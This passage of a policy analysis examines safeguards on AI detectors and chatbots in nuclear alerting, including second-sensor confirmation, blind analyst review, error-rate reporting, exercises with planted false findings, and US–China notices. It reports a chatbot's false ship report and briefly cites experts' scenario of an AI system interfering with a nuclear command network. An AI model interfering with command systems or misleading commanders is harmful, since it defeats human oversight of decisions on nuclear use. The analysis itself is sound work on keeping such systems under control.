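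That guidance included an October 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Its restriction on "informing" covered AI throughout the national-security agencies, not only at Strategic Command. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An agency could use this requirement to demand better tests of a launcher detector, but as Edwards describes it, the requirement sets no error rate and does not mention nuclear decisions. Section 1638 remains in force because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a law.

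The United States also has no common standard for checking what AI tools produce. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. They were commenting on the false report about a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen revealed, in which the chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepted signals. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot misled the military "under direct human supervision". A rule that only required a human in the loop would therefore not have prevented the error.

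Strategic Command has set limits on its own use of AI. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". In 2024 he said research must map the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI could bring into nuclear decisions. These commitments are sensible, but Strategic Command does not run NGA's detectors or decide how other agencies' analysts use chatbots.

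### Confirming a finding before an alert

One proposed rule would require a different sensor and a different model to confirm a finding before leaders take visible alert measures. A radar image would have to agree with the photograph of the empty base, and the model that reads the radar image would need training images that other people had collected and labelled.

In the earlier example of 50 sites, one model raised about 183 false flags a year. If leaders act only when a second, radar-based model with the same error rate agrees, and the two models' errors are independent, the number of false flags they act on falls to about two a year. If the radar model repeats one in ten of the first model's false flags, the number falls only to about 18.

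The rule requires a second training set, more satellite time and a wait for the next radar pass. The strongest objection is that it misses real departures. If each model misses 5% of them, both detect only about 90%. Agencies can reduce this harm by reporting a single flag immediately and using the second sensor only to decide how far to respond.

Requiring an analyst to review the original image costs less. At ten minutes each, reviewing 183 false flags a year takes about 30 hours, though keeping a qualified analyst on duty at all hours costs more than the reviews themselves. The rule is practical only for the few findings that might change an alert level, because NGA Maven makes millions of detections a day.

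The reviewer should examine a flagged image without seeing the software's marks or conclusion. A supervisor could mix it with older images of the same launcher yard, including some that show a real departure of launchers, and ask how many launchers each contains. This makes the reviewer's reading independent of the software's and lets the supervisor track the reviewer's accuracy. But the review doesn't catch anything the software failed to flag, and a tired reviewer who has seen fifty false flags may reject a real one.

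The review in the ship case worked, but Ynetnews reports it came so late that a rival could already have seen the aircraft. A rule for nuclear alerts should therefore require review before forces move.

### Reporting error rates

Agencies could attach an error rate to every machine finding. A report on a snow-covered base might read, "In tests, this detector found seven of ten launchers in snow." Readers would then see that an apparently empty yard was weak evidence that no launchers were there, and that the test was small.

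To provide such figures, agencies would have to test their models by region, season and type of launcher. Rivals would want this record of where the software fails, so the agencies might have to restrict it to a few readers.

An error rate can mislead if the image being analyzed differs from the test images. A reassuring rate may do more harm than no rate, since the West Point cadets followed advice more often when its source was described as extensively tested. The report should therefore include the number and kind of test images with the rate, and a statement if nobody has tested the model in similar conditions.

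Shanahan recommends a simpler rule for generative AI, the kind that writes text. He wants officials to disclose any use of it in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Disclosure takes little effort and would have prompted earlier questions about the Chinese ship. It gives readers less information than an error rate, but testers would struggle to produce a meaningful rate for a chatbot that answers a different question each time.

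### Planting false findings in exercises

Exercise organisers could insert a false launcher count into participants' intelligence reports, then record who catches it, at what stage and how quickly. They could also remove the word "probably" from one team's summary and keep it in another's. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI together with human operators in realistic conditions, such as when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Planted findings would extend such tests to the officials who read the reports.

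False data planted for an exercise can reach live systems. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the live displays at the American headquarters that watched for missile attacks, showing a massive Soviet strike. Fighters took off before officers had checked the satellites and radars and established that there were no missiles. Organisers would need to use separate networks and mark every false record unmistakably, although marks that participants can see make the test less realistic.

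Participants in an exercise also expect tricks, so they will probably catch more false findings than they would in normal operations. If every surprising report turns out to be planted, they may learn to dismiss surprising reports. Organisers should therefore include true findings and count how many participants wrongly reject. Even then, twenty planted findings can show where people usually catch errors, but are too few to show whether one in a hundred would get through.

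### Reviewing the systems around nuclear command

Shanahan wants leaders of nuclear-armed states to order risk studies that include ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and networks as well as nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' memo is more detailed but narrower. It proposes a standard framework for assessing AI in nuclear command and warhead maintenance. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it, and AI specialists would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees American nuclear modernisation.

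NGA, the imagery agency, is not among the agencies that would write or apply this framework, so a launcher detector could influence an alert without undergoing the review. Adding NGA would be easy, but the number of systems is a bigger problem. According to the Federation, the American nuclear command network has more than 200 components, not counting the ordinary systems that feed into it.

Reviewers of machine-learning intelligence should work backwards from the alert decision, because a review of every system would take so long that engineers would replace some of the software before it ended. Reviewers could take the ten or so indicators most likely to change an alert level and trace each one to the sensors and programs that supply it. They might find, for instance, that the "launchers have left" indicator depends on a detector that was never tested in snow. They would miss any route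 to the alert decision that nobody had thought of, such as an analyst's private use of a chatbot.

### Telling the rival

A government can also make its own movements easier to interpret. If it announces an exercise in advance, the rival's analysts know why missiles have left their base. Under START I, a 1991 arms control treaty, Washington and Moscow had to notify each other when mobile missiles dispersed for exercises. That treaty expired in 2009, and New START, its successor, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to announce major military exercises near their border.

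Advance notices of exercises can be valuable evidence. Suppose analysts put the chance that a departure precedes an attack at 1%. Suppose also that the rival announces 95% of its exercises and would announce a fake exercise as cover before 10% of attacks. A notice then lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.1%, while the absence of one raises it to about 15%. The drawback is that if a clerk forgets to send a notice, a routine exercise can cause alarm.

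A state that announces a dispersal exercise reveals something about when its launchers will be outside, though it need not reveal where they are going. China may consider even this too much, given its researchers' fears that American software will find its missiles. Notice of real dispersals in a crisis would be even harder to arrange, because a frightened government has little reason to help its rival search, and the rival might not believe that the move was defensive.

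Hotlines work faster and can cover unplanned events. A leader who sees that another country's launchers have left their base can ask that country's leader to explain. The equipment is cheap, but a hotline helps only if the other side answers. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller may also lie, or may have to reveal a secret source to ask a precise question.

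An agreed procedure could help with some of this. In September 2026, US and Chinese security experts urged their governments to prepare for an AI incident that leaves only minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their example is an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. As part of that preparation, the governments could agree on a standard question about unusual movements at missile bases, which officers could send without revealing what they had seen. Trump and Xi had already agreed at a meeting earlier that year to improve communication on AI risks, The Straits Times reports, and they expect to meet again in December.

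Perry World House argues that fast technical change need not delay agreements about AI itself, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. It adds that because much of AI is commercial, testing standards are partly public and so easier to cite in an agreement. Verification would still be difficult. An inspector can count missile silos but cannot easily confirm that an analyst looked at an image before signing a report. Notices and hotlines avoid this problem because each side can judge them by what it sees and hears.

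### The risk of delaying a true warning

Each additional check increases the risk that a true warning will arrive late or be lost. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many false alerts it prevents and how soon an attack might come.

Suppose a program raises 1,010 flags over many years, of which 10 precede a real attack. That is far more attacks than anyone should expect, but it keeps the numbers easy to read. As in the earlier alert example, a false alert causes a loss of 1 unit and has a 1% chance of provoking an attack that causes a loss of 800 units, so its expected loss is 9 units. A true warning that leaders reject or receive too late causes a loss of 200 units.

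A human review takes 10 minutes, removes 80% of false flags and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. Waiting for a second sensor takes four hours, removes 95% of false flags and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. The attack is equally likely at any moment in the period shown.

| Policy | False alerts | True warnings rejected | Loss if attacks come within 3 days | Within 12 hours | Within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
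| Raise the alert at every flag | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Ignore every flag | 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Review the image first | 200 | 0.2 | 1,845 | 1,867 | 1,922 |
| Wait for a second sensor | 50 | 0.5 | 656 | 1,183 | 2,450 |

Waiting for the second sensor prevents 950 false alerts. If attacks come within three days, about 0.5 true warnings on average are confirmed too late, in addition to the 0.5 that the sensor wrongly rejects. If attacks come within 12 hours, about three true warnings are confirmed too late. If they come within four hours, all of them are, and waiting does worse than ignoring the software.

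The objection therefore holds for fast attacks. But without any check, leaders in this example would do better to ignore every flag, and so would miss all ten true warnings. A check that rejects a few true warnings can make the rest credible enough to act on.

The result changes for measures that do not frighten the rival, such as cancelling leave. With no risk of provocation, raising the alert at every flag leads to a loss of 1,000 units, compared with 245 to 322 if a person reviews the image first. Waiting for the second sensor leads to a loss of 256 units if attacks come within three days, but 2,050 if they come within four hours. It therefore makes sense to take quiet precautions after a quick human review, and to wait for the second sensor only before measures the rival can see.

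Several checks in a row can suppress warnings even when each one seems harmless. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of true warnings, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 14%. An agency can avoid this by letting reviewers add doubts to a report but not withhold it.

According to Clubic, keeping humans in control during a nuclear alert also means giving them time to verify what AI reports. But verification needs a deadline, so that leaders decide with the evidence they have if cloud, a broken satellite or a slow office delays a second image.
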